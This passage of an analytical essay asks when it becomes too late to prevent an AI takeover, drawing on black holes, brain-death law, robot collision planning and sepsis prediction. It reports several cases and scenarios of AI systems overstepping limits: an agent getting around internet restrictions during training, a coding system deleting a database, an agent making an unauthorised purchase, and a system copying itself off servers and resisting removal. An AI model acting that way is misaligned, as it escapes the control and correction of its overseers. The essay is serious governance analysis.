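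Unlike the horizon, some points of no return do depend on the engine. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy has the mass of about 4.3 million Suns, and its horizon has a radius of about 12.7 million kilometres. A ship at rest near it, with an engine that can only push straight outwards at up to 10 m/s², would fall in from anywhere within about 7.5 billion kilometres of the centre, because gravity there is stronger than the engine. The ship's point of no return is therefore almost 600 times as far out as the horizon. An engine four times as strong would halve that distance. Further improvements to the engine would keep moving the point of no return inwards, but never inside the horizon.

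In general, the date based on everything physics permits is the latest any planner could have, so once it has passed, it has passed for everyone. The definition still includes the intervention set, but nobody can widen it. The other inputs also matter. The crew can't get out, but they may have some choice about how to spend their remaining time. Even the default course matters, because physicists define an event horizon by everything that will ever happen to the black hole. If enough matter will fall in later, a ship can already be inside the horizon before that matter arrives.

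Physics could set a date like this for AI in at least one case. If AI systems sent probes to the nearest stars at almost the speed of light, nobody who set out a year later could get there first. But a takeover would probably be long over by then.

Before that, physics rules out very little, which is why the participant in the LessWrong thread could say that someone "could" always type in the code of a friendly AI. No law of nature forbids any sequence of keystrokes, so if every physically possible action counts as available, some plan always works and there is no point of no return. The remark goes slightly too far, because the plan fails once no human can reach a working computer, or once the AI systems in charge can defeat any new AI. But the takeover has already happened by then, so counting every physically possible action gives planners a date no more useful than the one Kokotajlo told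 them to stop using.

The laws of physics don't rule out the typing plan, so to exclude it we need a condition about what people know or could find out. A one-megabyte program contains about 8 million bits, so someone typing at random would have one chance in 2^8,000,000 of producing a particular one.

### What is technically ready

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies are building ways to stop dangerous systems in an emergency. A company can turn off individual servers, but no single button shuts off a powerful system, which runs across many computers. Researchers also don't yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. An analyst who counts shutdown as an available intervention will therefore place the point of no return later than one who excludes it because nobody has shown that it would work.

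Technical readiness depends partly on lead time. Suppose engineers know how to build a shutdown mechanism and need 18 months to install it in every data centre. The mechanism isn't ready today, but a plan to install and then use it is available, with a lead time of 18 months. If nobody knows how to build the mechanism, the plan has no known lead time. It becomes a research project that may produce nothing, and any estimate of its chance of success has to reflect that.

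### Hard and soft points of no return

In a 2025 essay, which he introduced on LessWrong in the post *AI timelines and points of no return*, Gabriel Alfour distinguished humanity's ability to turn AI systems off from its willingness to do so. His hard point of no return is the moment when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. At the soft point, humanity could still turn them off but won't. Alfour thinks people underrate the soft point, that it will quite likely come first, and that it is roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one.

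If each point marks the loss of any real chance of turning the systems off, the soft point can't come after the hard one, because once people are unable to turn the systems off, their willingness to do so makes no difference. Alfour also claims that there will probably be a gap between the two points, during which people have the means to stop AI systems but don't use them.

He describes the soft point in two ways. In the post, it comes when people don't want to turn the systems off, for example because the economy, the military or their own romantic relationships depend on them. In the essay, it comes when there isn't enough geopolitical will left. The second can happen without the first, since a minister may badly want to shut a system down and find no other government to join her. One commenter illustrated the first kind of reluctance with GPT-4o, which OpenAI discontinued when it released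 GPT-5 and then brought back for paying users because the public liked it. Attachment can evidently reverse a shutdown, though OpenAI was replacing a product rather than trying to prevent a disaster.

Alfour replied to the objection that political will comes and goes by saying he should have made clear that he meant a situation with no going back, in a world so captive that "there's not really any independent will to govern left". This makes the soft point a stronger claim, because for the will to be gone for good, the country must also have lost the means by which people could form a different will and act on it, such as a legislature or regulator that doesn't depend on the AI companies. A government's refusal to regulate AI this year is therefore weak evidence that the soft point has passed, since it may change its mind next year.

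Alfour also thinks it is no longer conceivable that a single G20 country would make a ban on superintelligence its priority, or that a Western country would lead a fight against the big technology companies. The commenter who raised the objection about fluctuating will thought both were still conceivable and gave scenarios. Xi Jinping might decide that superintelligence has to be stopped, order a secret study of feasible ways to do it, and then demand negotiations under threat of nuclear war. In a democracy, mass unemployment caused by AI might bring opponents of AI to power, if an election comes in time. The commenter admitted that these scenarios are unpleasant and might not work, since a small developer might build superintelligence anyway.

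Both argue about what is conceivable, which is the wrong test because a scenario can be easy to imagine and still be far less likely than any threshold a planner would choose. The nuclear threat also shows that an intervention might prevent one catastrophe by risking another, so a planner who counts it as available should say whether the goal is to avoid only an AI takeover or any disaster on that scale.

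Whether unwillingness makes an intervention unavailable also depends on who is unwilling. A campaign group has to predict what its government will do, so if the government is certain to refuse, a shutdown order isn't available to the group. The government can't count its own refusal as making the order unavailable. A minister who says it is too late to shut the data centres because the government is unwilling has restated the government's decision without giving a reason for it. It isn't too late for the government as long as it could give the order and the order would work.

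### The pauses of 2026

Developers' willingness to pause AI development changed quickly in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by August, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

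On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training and tool use with its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By the end of the month it had also shelved the October release of its next model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

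Governments moved less. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered an essay in which Kokotajlo and his co-authors called for a deal between all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. It listed a gridlocked Congress among the obstacles. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in late September to a dialogue on superintelligence, which falls short of a slowdown. Days later, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The accord he signed with six technology companies on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

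The companies' pauses are evidence that AI developers are still willing to stop some work. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch within weeks of incidents that alarmed it. But each company stopped only its own work, after its own incidents, for as long as it saw fit. A halt binding every company is a different intervention, and at the start of October 2026 the US president opposed it. Whether the will to intervene exists therefore depends on which of these interventions is in the set. The will to pause might also disappear after a few months without incidents, if a few weeks of them can create it.

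### Irreversible and permanent death

Doctors and lawyers have had a similar dispute about the difference between "cannot" and "will not". Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that most US states adopted after 1980, a person is dead after the "irreversible" cessation of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. The neurologist James Bernat (2023) contrasts "irreversible" with "permanent" in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*. The loss of a function is irreversible if nobody can restore it with available technology. The loss is permanent if the function won't restart by itself and doctors won't try to restart it.

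In terms of the three widths, "irreversible" depends on what is technically ready, and "permanent" depends on what people are willing to do. Bernat explicitly excludes the widest set, since he requires restoration to be impossible in practice rather than in theory. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* also reports his view that permanence, unlike irreversibility, depends on people's intentions or actions.

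The difference matters for organ donation. When doctors withdraw life support from a donor and the circulation stops, they wait a few minutes, declare death and remove the organs, which they may do only if the donor is dead. But *When are you dead enough to be a donor?* points out that after five minutes or even much longer, doctors could still restart a ventilator, and in some patients circulation and breathing would then resume. The loss of these functions is permanent because the doctors have decided not to try to restore them, but it isn't yet irreversible.

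Bernat defended the practice in *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination* (2010). Once circulation won't restart by itself and nobody will restart it, irreversible loss follows rapidly and inevitably, so he called permanence "a perfect surrogate indicator" for irreversibility. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* argues that if death is by definition irreversible, these donors aren't dead yet. In *The Debate over Death Determination in DCD*, Bernat granted this from what he called a purely ontological perspective, but maintained that doctors rightly use the earlier moment in practice, as they do for other patients who have asked not to be resuscitated.

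Alexander Capron, who directed the staff of the presidential commission behind the 1980 Act, told Bernat that they had used "irreversible" and "permanent" interchangeably and had meant "permanent". When the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, tried to revise the Act, it couldn't settle on a word. A discussion draft, *Uniform Determination of Death Act (20__)* (2023), has one option with "irreversible" and another with "permanent". The American College of Physicians, a professional body, supported "permanent" for circulation and breathing and "irreversible" for the brain (ACP 2023).

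The commission stopped work indefinitely in autumn 2023. In Scientific American's *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer*, the neurologist Ariane Lewis explained that the commission feared views about death were too diverse for many states to adopt a revision. Most of the trouble was about brain death rather than these two words. *The Enigma of Brain Death* attributes the failure to the discovery that a body can stay biologically alive for years after a diagnosis of brain death.

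Alfour's soft point of no return resembles permanent loss, and his claim that it is about as irrecoverable as the hard point resembles Bernat's claim that permanence can serve as a surrogate for irreversibility. Bernat's claim relies on a written order making it practically certain that nobody will attempt resuscitation, and on the body deteriorating so fast that resuscitation soon becomes impossible. With AI, nobody has made a binding commitment never to switch the systems off, and the gap between the soft and hard points could last years, during which opinions may change. Permanence is a poor surrogate for irreversibility under those conditions, though it would become a better one if AI capabilities were growing so fast that the gap shrank to weeks.

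The two cases also differ in who decides. Many of these patients have refused resuscitation themselves, whereas people whose governments decline to stop a dangerous AI system may not have agreed to that decision.

### How the set changes over time

Medicine also shows how new tools enlarge the set of available interventions. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, describes how ventilators let doctors interrupt or reverse the process of dying, so that death came to depend partly on whether they decided to try. In advanced health systems, according to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, a patient whose heart has stopped can die only after doctors stop or withhold resuscitation and machines that take over the circulation.

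A claim that something is impossible can therefore be correct when someone makes it and false later. In 1981 Bernat and two colleagues wrote that a patient on a ventilator with a totally destroyed brain was no longer an organism but a group of artificially maintained parts. At the time, intensive care units could keep such patients stable for no more than two to ten days. Doctors have since kept some such patients stable for months or years. Bernat himself later wrote, with Molina-Pérez and Dalle Ave in *Inconsistency between the circulatory and the brain criteria of death*, that the statement was justified when it was written but that advances in life support "have rendered it untrue".

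With AI, technical progress can also reduce the set of available interventions. The best example is a halt, meaning an agreement to stop developing more dangerous systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a halt that would last until development can continue without risks such as human extinction. Today's safe AI applications would stay available. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. A halt is easier to enforce while dangerous systems still need huge numbers of chips. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, sees this need for chips as a significant source of leverage because they come from a very specific supply chain.

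Control over chips gives less leverage as training requires fewer of them. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips to train a dangerous system today, inspectors can find any site with at least 10,000, and the number of chips needed falls by two-thirds every year. After a little over two years, someone could train the system at a site too small for the inspectors to find. A treaty that took three years to negotiate would come too late, even if governments were still as willing to sign it as they are now. Wider access to chips also makes monitoring harder, because there are more sites and owners to watch.

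Better inspection would keep the halt enforceable for longer, lasting a little over four years if inspectors could find sites with only 1,000 chips. If the treaty also stopped research into more efficient training, the number of chips needed for training would stop falling, so a halt that starts early could remain enforceable for much longer than one that starts late.

A halt also requires more than one country to take part, and Carlsmith argues that the incentives may favor it more than people assume. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Getting there first lowers the risk by ten percentage points if the rival is rushing, but raises it by forty if the rival is holding back. So each country may want to do whatever the other does, and a belief that the rival will never slow down can be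 self-fulfilling. An adviser who tells two such governments that it is too late for a halt could therefore help make that true.

The example assumes that both governments accept the risk figures. Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush ahead regardless of what the other does. A company or country that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead over its competitors, which limits what unilateral pauses like those of 2026 can achieve.

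### Whether a passed point can be "unpassed"

A fully specified point of no return can't be unpassed, because by definition the chance of preventing the outcome never rises above the threshold again. Bernat treats death the same way in a view quoted in *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, where anyone who recovers was only dying. Likewise, suppose people announced that it was too late to prevent an AI takeover and gave up, but humans later regained the ability to prevent it. If the set of available interventions had always included the action that saved them, the announcement was mistaken.

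The exception is when the set of interventions changes. Suppose analysts correctly calculate that none of today's shutdown methods will work after 2033, and an engineer invents a better method in 2035. The date for the old methods has still passed, but the date for a set that includes the new method may not have. If the analysts included research into new methods in their set, they had to estimate its chance of success, and their estimate may have been too low. If they counted only existing methods, their date was correct, but it was not a reason to stop looking for new ones.

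The same goes for political will. Anyone deciding whether to join a campaign to change governments' minds needs to know the date of the point of no return for a set of interventions that includes the campaign.

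## Whose control is lost, and what would count as regaining it

Suppose companies in two states, A and B, are working towards an AI system that will take over the world in year 10 if nobody intervenes. For the first three years, each state makes parts for AI chips that the other can't replace, so either government can halt development everywhere by closing its own laboratories and withholding its parts. From year 3, each state can make everything itself, so if one stops, the other carries on. Until year 8, the two governments can still halt development by acting together. After that, training the system takes so few chips that inspectors can't find the sites.

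If A's government acts alone, its point of no return is year 3, because B's behaviour is part of its default course. The same is true of B's government, with the roles reversed. If the two governments act as one, their point of no return is year 8, because together they decide what both states do. The technology and the date of the takeover are the same in both cases.

Planners with less power reach their point of no return earlier. A company in A can stop only its own work, and if its closest rival is six months behind, stopping would delay the takeover by about six months. Campaigners, the kind of "we" that Kokotajlo had in mind, can't close any laboratories. Suppose they need four years to persuade both governments, which then need two more years to negotiate a halt.

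| Planner | What the planner can do | What the planner takes as given | Last moment to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company in A | Stop its own work | Its rivals and both governments | None, even in year 0 |
| Campaigners | Persuade both governments | How long persuasion and negotiation take | Year 2 |
| A's government alone | Stop work in A and withhold parts | B's government | Year 3 |
| Both governments, already agreed | Stop work in both states | How few chips training needs | Year 8 |

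A's government should count offering B a treaty among its interventions, and if it does, year 3 is too early a date for its point of no return. It then has to estimate the probability that B will agree. Suppose that in year 5 it estimates a 30% chance that B will agree in time, and an 80% chance that a joint halt would then hold. Its chance of avoidance is 24%, which is above a threshold of 5%, so it isn't too late. If it thought B had only a 5% chance of agreeing, its chance of avoidance would be 4%, and it would be too late.

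B's government may be making the same calculation about A. As in Carlsmith's example, both could then give up on a joint halt, which in this case has an 80% chance of working. Neither has necessarily made a mistake, since each may be right that the other would refuse because it expects a refusal. When an adviser tells one government that it is too late, the government should ask whether the adviser has assumed that the other government's behaviour can't change.

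The earlier proof about coalitions implies that humanity acting together would have the latest point of no return. But it isn't obvious that humanity can act as a single planner, or that it has ever been in control of anything.

### What it takes to be in control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control of AI rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be things that would happen anyway, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise. On this definition, people can be in control without directing any AI system, as long as they can still get what they want, such as a reliable supply of food.

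Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control, and each could fail in the example of the two states. A government has to be able to set goals and replace those that fail, which a deadlocked parliament can't do. It needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. If its inspectors can't find the training sites, the loop fails at the first step. It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever happens, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A missile defence that can shoot down any single missile may still lack the capacity to stop a thousand at once. Finally, the people and systems it relies on must have goals that fit its own, so a ministry that secretly protects its favourite AI company could undermine the halt.

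Their main conclusion is that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. If a delivery driver steals his truck and everything in it, he is in control and the company isn't. If the truck breaks down instead, the company has lost control of one truck but can send another, so it may still control its deliveries. Some survivors of the *Titanic* lost control of when they would arrive and what they would bring, but they still reached America alive.

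The phrase "human control" doesn't specify which people have control or at what level. If the executives of one company could direct AI systems that nobody else could restrain, the systems would be under human control, but most people would have no control over them. If a government ended an AI crisis by putting every powerful system under a single ministry, humans would have regained control of the systems, but parliament and the public might have lost control of the ministry. A promise to keep AI under human control therefore doesn't guarantee citizens any say over it.

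According to Chin and colleagues, humanity as a whole has no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. They say it did have a working loop in one case, when people noticed that the ozone layer was thinning and banned the chemicals responsible. Governments did this through agreements that let them act together. Without such an arrangement for AI, the date for "humanity acting together" is only an upper limit, because people would have to start well before then to build the arrangement and use it in time.

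Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through APIs in 2025. A fault in those services could leave thousands of firms unable to work at the same time, and no human or AI would gain control as a result.

The definition is so broad that, as Chin and colleagues accept, people lose control when they miss trains and governments lose it when they lose elections. They conclude that some loss of control is commonplace. Losing control in their sense therefore doesn't imply passing a point of no return. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and count only the latter towards control. So a government that could shut down a dangerous AI system but never would is not in control, although its refusal doesn't mean it is too late to act.

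Their account makes regaining control easy in some cases. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can stay in control by booking a later flight, because changing a goal that has become unattainable is part of being in control. Chin and colleagues would deny that humanity could regain control by wanting only what AI systems allow, since they count it as a failure to replace a good goal with one that undermines a higher goal. This test works for the tourist, whose higher goal is still her holiday. It works less well if AI systems have changed people's higher goals too, which Chin and colleagues worry about with the algorithms that select what people see on social media. Judging whether people have regained control requires choosing between the goals they had before and the goals they have now.

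### Does lost control have to stay lost?

Definitions of loss of control in policy documents are narrower, since they all concern AI systems that humans fail to control. They differ on whether the loss has to last. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected many of these definitions and concluded that there was no consensus.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review by experts from many countries, describes AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from the same year, includes the same condition about regaining control. The 2025 Shanghai statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, also describes systems outside "anyone's control", but it omits that condition and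 adds that the systems pose catastrophic and existential risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models also omits the condition and covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A RAND report on emergency preparedness describes situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

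| Definition, as Stix and colleagues quote it | Who has lost control | Does it require that control is hard or impossible to regain? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (2025) | Everyone | Yes, there is "no clear path" |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | Humans | Yes, in the same words |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Humans, without specifying which | No |
| RAND (2025) | Whoever oversees the system | No |
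| Shanghai statement (2025) | Everyone | No |

Even the two definitions with a condition about regaining control don't specify who would have to regain it. Suppose an AI system copies itself out of a company's servers. For the first day, all the copies are on machines the company rents, and it can delete them. For the first week, they are all in one country, whose government can order every data centre to search for them. For the first month, a group of governments could still find them all together. After three days, the company has no path to regaining control, but the country's government does. By the International AI Safety Report's definition, this isn't yet a loss of control, because somebody could still regain it. By the Code's definition, it is a loss of control if "humans" means the people who run the model.

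"No clear path" to regaining control is also a weaker condition than "no path". Stix and colleagues discuss a published scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People take the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow. Stix and colleagues think the scenario fits the International AI Safety Report's definition as well as the Code's, although humans eventually regain control. On their reading, even the strictest definition in the table includes losses that people later reverse. A stricter reader could object that taking the systems offline was always a path to regaining control.

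The Code's definition raises the opposite problem, because humans already fail to direct AI systems reliably. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They argue that the Code can't be meant to include such cases, because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote the Code's list of possible sources of the risk, which includes deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. These examples suggest something worse than a mistaken purchase, though they are only possible sources. The definition also doesn't make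 clear whether humans must lose all three abilities or only one. A model that ignores instructions but that anyone can switch off would count only if losing one is enough.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 falls between these cases. What OpenAI's agents did was far more serious than buying the wrong item, and the Code's wording could reasonably cover it. The wording of the 2025 International AI Safety Report hardly covers it, because OpenAI could still act to contain its agents.

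If a definition of losing control says nothing about regaining it, every loss of control has two deadlines, one for preventing it and one for reversing it. In the example of the escaped system, the company can prevent the escape until the moment it happens and can reverse it for a day afterward. A definition that requires "no clear path" to regaining control partly merges the two deadlines, because by the time people can say they have lost control in this sense, the deadline for reversing the loss has passed or they can't see how to meet it.

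### A scale for lost control

Stix and colleagues propose replacing the single term "loss of control" with three degrees. A deviation causes some harm but is easy to contain. A bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

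Stix and colleagues arrived at these degrees by reviewing 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They plotted these 12 by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm). Eight were bounded, four, all about extinction, were strict, and none were deviations. They set the threshold between deviation and the other two degrees at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

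The graph can't show whether control could be regained, because both axes use the same estimate of damage in dollars. The scale is logarithmic and runs from 0 for one dollar to 100 for $550 trillion. A blackout that did $30 billion of damage in one day would score 71 for persistence, while an AI system that cost $10 million a year for a century and could never be removed would score only 61. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence needn't be equivalent, but they think the two are close enough for the scenarios on their graph. They may be right about those 12, since the extinction scenarios are at the top on any measure, but severity and persistence can differ widely in other events, as in the two examples above.

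Persistence also covers only stopping harm, not undoing it. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which doesn't include standing the fallen ones up again. A disaster that killed a million people in an hour and then ended by itself would have low persistence, even though the deaths were permanent. Yet they describe a strict loss of control as one from which no future action would let society recover, and recovery involves undoing the damage as well as stopping it. They leave human disempowerment out of their study because its nature is uncertain. A world in which people live comfortably but can never again direct their AI systems would be hard to place on the graph, since it might do no economic damage.

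### Irreversibility as a probability

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express irreversibility as a number between zero and one. They start from a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI has played a part, and consider three permanent endpoints. Humans could die out, civilisation could lose for good the capacity it needs for a viable future, or humanity could permanently lose its meaningful influence over its own future. Then

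I = 1 − Q, where Q = P(none of the endpoints occurs, given the catastrophe).

If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and Q is 80%, irreversibility is 1 − Q, or 20%, and the risk of reaching a permanent endpoint through a catastrophe is 2%. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for endpoints that people reach without a catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment.

Q is roughly a probability of recovery, but it also includes cases in which people never lose what matters. It depends on which catastrophe the analyst starts from, and would be much higher after a week without electricity than after AI systems had taken command of every army. It also depends on the time horizon, since a longer period gives people more time to rebuild or regain their influence, but also more time to die out. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failing to recover by some date doesn't show that a loss is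 permanent.

People have to avoid all three endpoints. If the chance of avoiding each one is 90%, the chance of avoiding all three is 73% when the endpoints are independent. It could be as high as 90% if the same failures lead to all of them, and it is 70% if they never occur together. For the endpoint about influence, Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify how influence has to be distributed among people, so their definition doesn't settle whether humanity would have recovered if a dozen people controlled every AI system.

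A successful safety measure can even increase irreversibility. Suppose that out of every 100 possible futures, ten contain a catastrophe and people recover in eight of those ten, so irreversibility is 20%. If a safety measure then prevents six of the eight recoverable catastrophes and one of the two permanent ones, three catastrophes remain, one of them permanent. Irreversibility has risen to 33%, although the risk of a permanent catastrophe has halved. Sienicki and Sienicki point out this effect themselves and recommend comparing the overall risks.

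Q also differs from the chance of avoidance that defines a point of no return, because Q depends on what people will probably do, not on what they could achieve with their best plan. Suppose that after a catastrophe, two states would have a 60% chance of restoring human control if they cooperated and a 5% chance if they didn't, but they are only 10% likely to cooperate. Q is then about 10%, and irreversibility is about 90%. But the chance of avoidance for the two states acting together is 60%. They would be wrong to call the catastrophe irreversible just because they are unlikely to cooperate.

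## What the planner knows

Penicillin would have saved many of the people who died of blood poisoning in 1900. The mould that makes penicillin already existed, but Alexander Fleming didn't discover the drug until 1928. These deaths were avoidable if we count everything people could physically have done, but not if we count only what a doctor knew to do or could have found out before the patient died.

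An outcome is avoidable in fact if some action in the intervention set would prevent it. It is avoidable for the planner if the planner has a good enough chance of finding that action and choosing it in time. In an extreme example of the difference, a commenter under Kokotajlo's post suggested that if nobody can make advanced AI safe, the point of no return was 1837, because Charles Babbage could have kept quiet about his design for a computer. But Babbage knew of no reason to keep quiet.

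### Two flaws and time to repair one

Suppose an AI system will seize power in six months because of a flaw in its design, and nobody can switch it off. Its engineers know it has either flaw A or flaw B, and they think the two are equally likely. They can repair either flaw, but each repair takes six months and doesn't fix the other flaw.

Repair A will prevent the takeover if the system has flaw A, and repair B will if it has flaw B. The takeover is therefore avoidable either way, but the engineers must pick one repair without knowing which flaw the system has, so their best chance of preventing it is 50%. Someone who knew the flaw would have a 100% chance with the same tools and deadline.

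Half is still a good chance, but if there were 200 equally likely flaws, the engineers' best chance would be 0.5%. With a threshold of 1%, it would be too late for them, even though each flaw had a repair that worked. If they had an extra week and a test that could identify the flaw in that time, their chance would be 100% again. Finding out what is wrong is therefore also an intervention, and an analyst who lists only the repairs will place the point of no return too early.

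The engineers could also be confident and wrong. If they are sure the system has flaw A when it has flaw B, they will calculate that they are safe and then make a useless repair. An outside expert might know that repair B would work, but she would have to convince the engineers before the six months begin. If she can't, they will fail to prevent a takeover that repair B would have prevented.

### When the planner can't predict other people

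A robot crossing a busy pedestrian zone has good information about its own brakes but very little about where people will walk next. Althoff and colleagues point out that with so little information about the pedestrians, nobody can determine whether the robot is in an inevitable collision state. The robot can stop in time if the man in front of it steps left, but it might not if he steps right.

The robot could assume the worst about where people will walk. Someone who walks at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 90 metres after a minute, so to be safe whatever people do, the robot has to keep out of a disc around each person, and the discs grow as it plans further ahead. Antoine Bautin, Luis Martinez and Thierry Fraichard noted in *Inevitable Collision States: a Probabilistic Perspective* (2010) that on this assumption every state is an inevitable collision state, since the discs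 eventually cover everywhere the robot could go. The robot would classify a collision as inevitable even in an almost empty square. A government that accepts only plans that work no matter what other governments and companies do could likewise conclude, in almost any year, that it is too late.

Both groups of roboticists therefore replaced the yes-or-no question with a probability. They estimate the probability of a collision for each manoeuvre the robot could make. The lowest of these is the probability that the robot will collide even if it makes the best manoeuvre. Bautin and colleagues stop looking ahead once their predictions are so vague that an obstacle is equally likely to be anywhere.

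This probability depends on how the engineer expects people to behave. In one simulation by Althoff and colleagues, a robot moves at half a metre per second towards three obstacles that stand for people. The probability of a collision is 40% if they ignore the robot and 18% if they try to avoid it, with varying effort. The robot's position, speed and brakes are the same in both cases. An engineer who accepted at most a 30% chance of a collision would conclude that the robot had passed its point of no return under the first prediction but not under the second.

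In hundreds of randomly generated scenes, taking avoidance into account reduced the collision probability by up to 48% on average, depending on how far away the obstacles started. It made no difference when they started more than 1.3 metres away, because the probability was zero either way.

An engineer could find out which model predicts better by filming the square for a week, though that wouldn't reveal what one particular man will do. Both figures are also rough. At each moment, the calculation counts only the person the robot is most likely to hit, which understates the risk. It also checks only a limited number of braking manoeuvres, which can overstate it.

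A further difficulty is that the robot's best manoeuvre depends on how people react, and their reactions depend on the manoeuvre. Althoff and colleagues get around this by choosing the manoeuvre as if people would ignore the robot, then letting them react to it. They also assume that nobody is trying to hit the robot, in which case treating people as oblivious can only overestimate the danger. That assumption would be unsafe for someone trying to prevent an AI takeover, since an AI system might anticipate the plan and work against it. A planner who treated such a system as a passive obstacle could think there was still time to intervene when there wasn't.

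### Dead ends in hospital records

Records of thousands of hospital patients who died and thousands who recovered might make it possible to learn when it becomes too late to save someone. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, tried this using records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. They define a medical dead end as a state from which the patient will die regardless of all future treatments.

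They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and recorded 44 measurements at each step, along with how much fluid and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure the doctors gave. Five levels of each made 25 possible treatments per step. One neural network summarised the patient's history as a state. Another estimated, for each treatment, the lowest probability of death that doctors could achieve if they gave that treatment now and chose as well as possible afterwards. A third estimated the highest achievable probability of recovery. In a true dead end, every treatment would have a 100% probability of death and a 0% probability of recovery.

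Estimates from limited data are never that exact, so Fatemi and colleagues set much looser thresholds. For a "red flag", they used estimated probabilities of 25% for death and 75% for recovery, because these values best separated the patients who died from those who survived. They tested the flags on 2,942 patients whose records they hadn't used for training, 282 of whom died.

They report that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead end up to 48 hours before their recorded death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Of those who died, 5% had a red flag throughout their last 24 hours, and 13.9% throughout their last eight. So the flags can appear two days before death, but in this test they did so for about eight patients at most. For most of the others, either doctors could still have saved the patient until near the end, or the method failed to detect that it was too late.

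A red flag also doesn't always mean a dead end. About a third of the patients who died had one for more than eight hours, but so did 0.5% of the survivors. That is roughly 92 deaths and 13 recoveries, so about one in eight patients with such a long red flag survived. The method is part of the reason, because Fatemi and colleagues judged each state by the median of the 25 treatments rather than the best one, for which their estimates were too unreliable. They warn doctors not to read a red flag as an exact dead end or use it as grounds for refusing treatment.

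Even with perfect estimates, "regardless of all future treatments" would cover only the treatments in the data. The 25 choices don't include surgery, a different antibiotic or a drug not yet invented. Some combinations of fluid and drug may also be so rare in very sick patients that the networks must extrapolate their effects. The same method applied to hospital records from 1900 would have classified many infections as dead ends, including some that penicillin could have cured.

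Some deaths in the records may also have resulted from doctors stopping treatment. Fatemi and colleagues count the last entry in a dying patient's record as the death, even when doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked them to stop. If doctors always stop treating patients in a certain state because they consider it hopeless, the records will show that everyone in that state died, whether or not treatment could have saved them. The researchers haven't yet tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to review its advice.

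This approach's most useful feature may be that it requires less knowledge than finding the best treatment. A doctor who can't tell which of the 25 treatments is best may still have enough evidence to know that one of them is dangerous. Under Fatemi and colleagues' rule, if a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death, doctors should choose it at most 20% of the time. People trying to keep control of AI could also look for steps to avoid before they know the best plan, but the only records they can learn from are of failures much smaller than a takeover.

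### Judging the date afterwards

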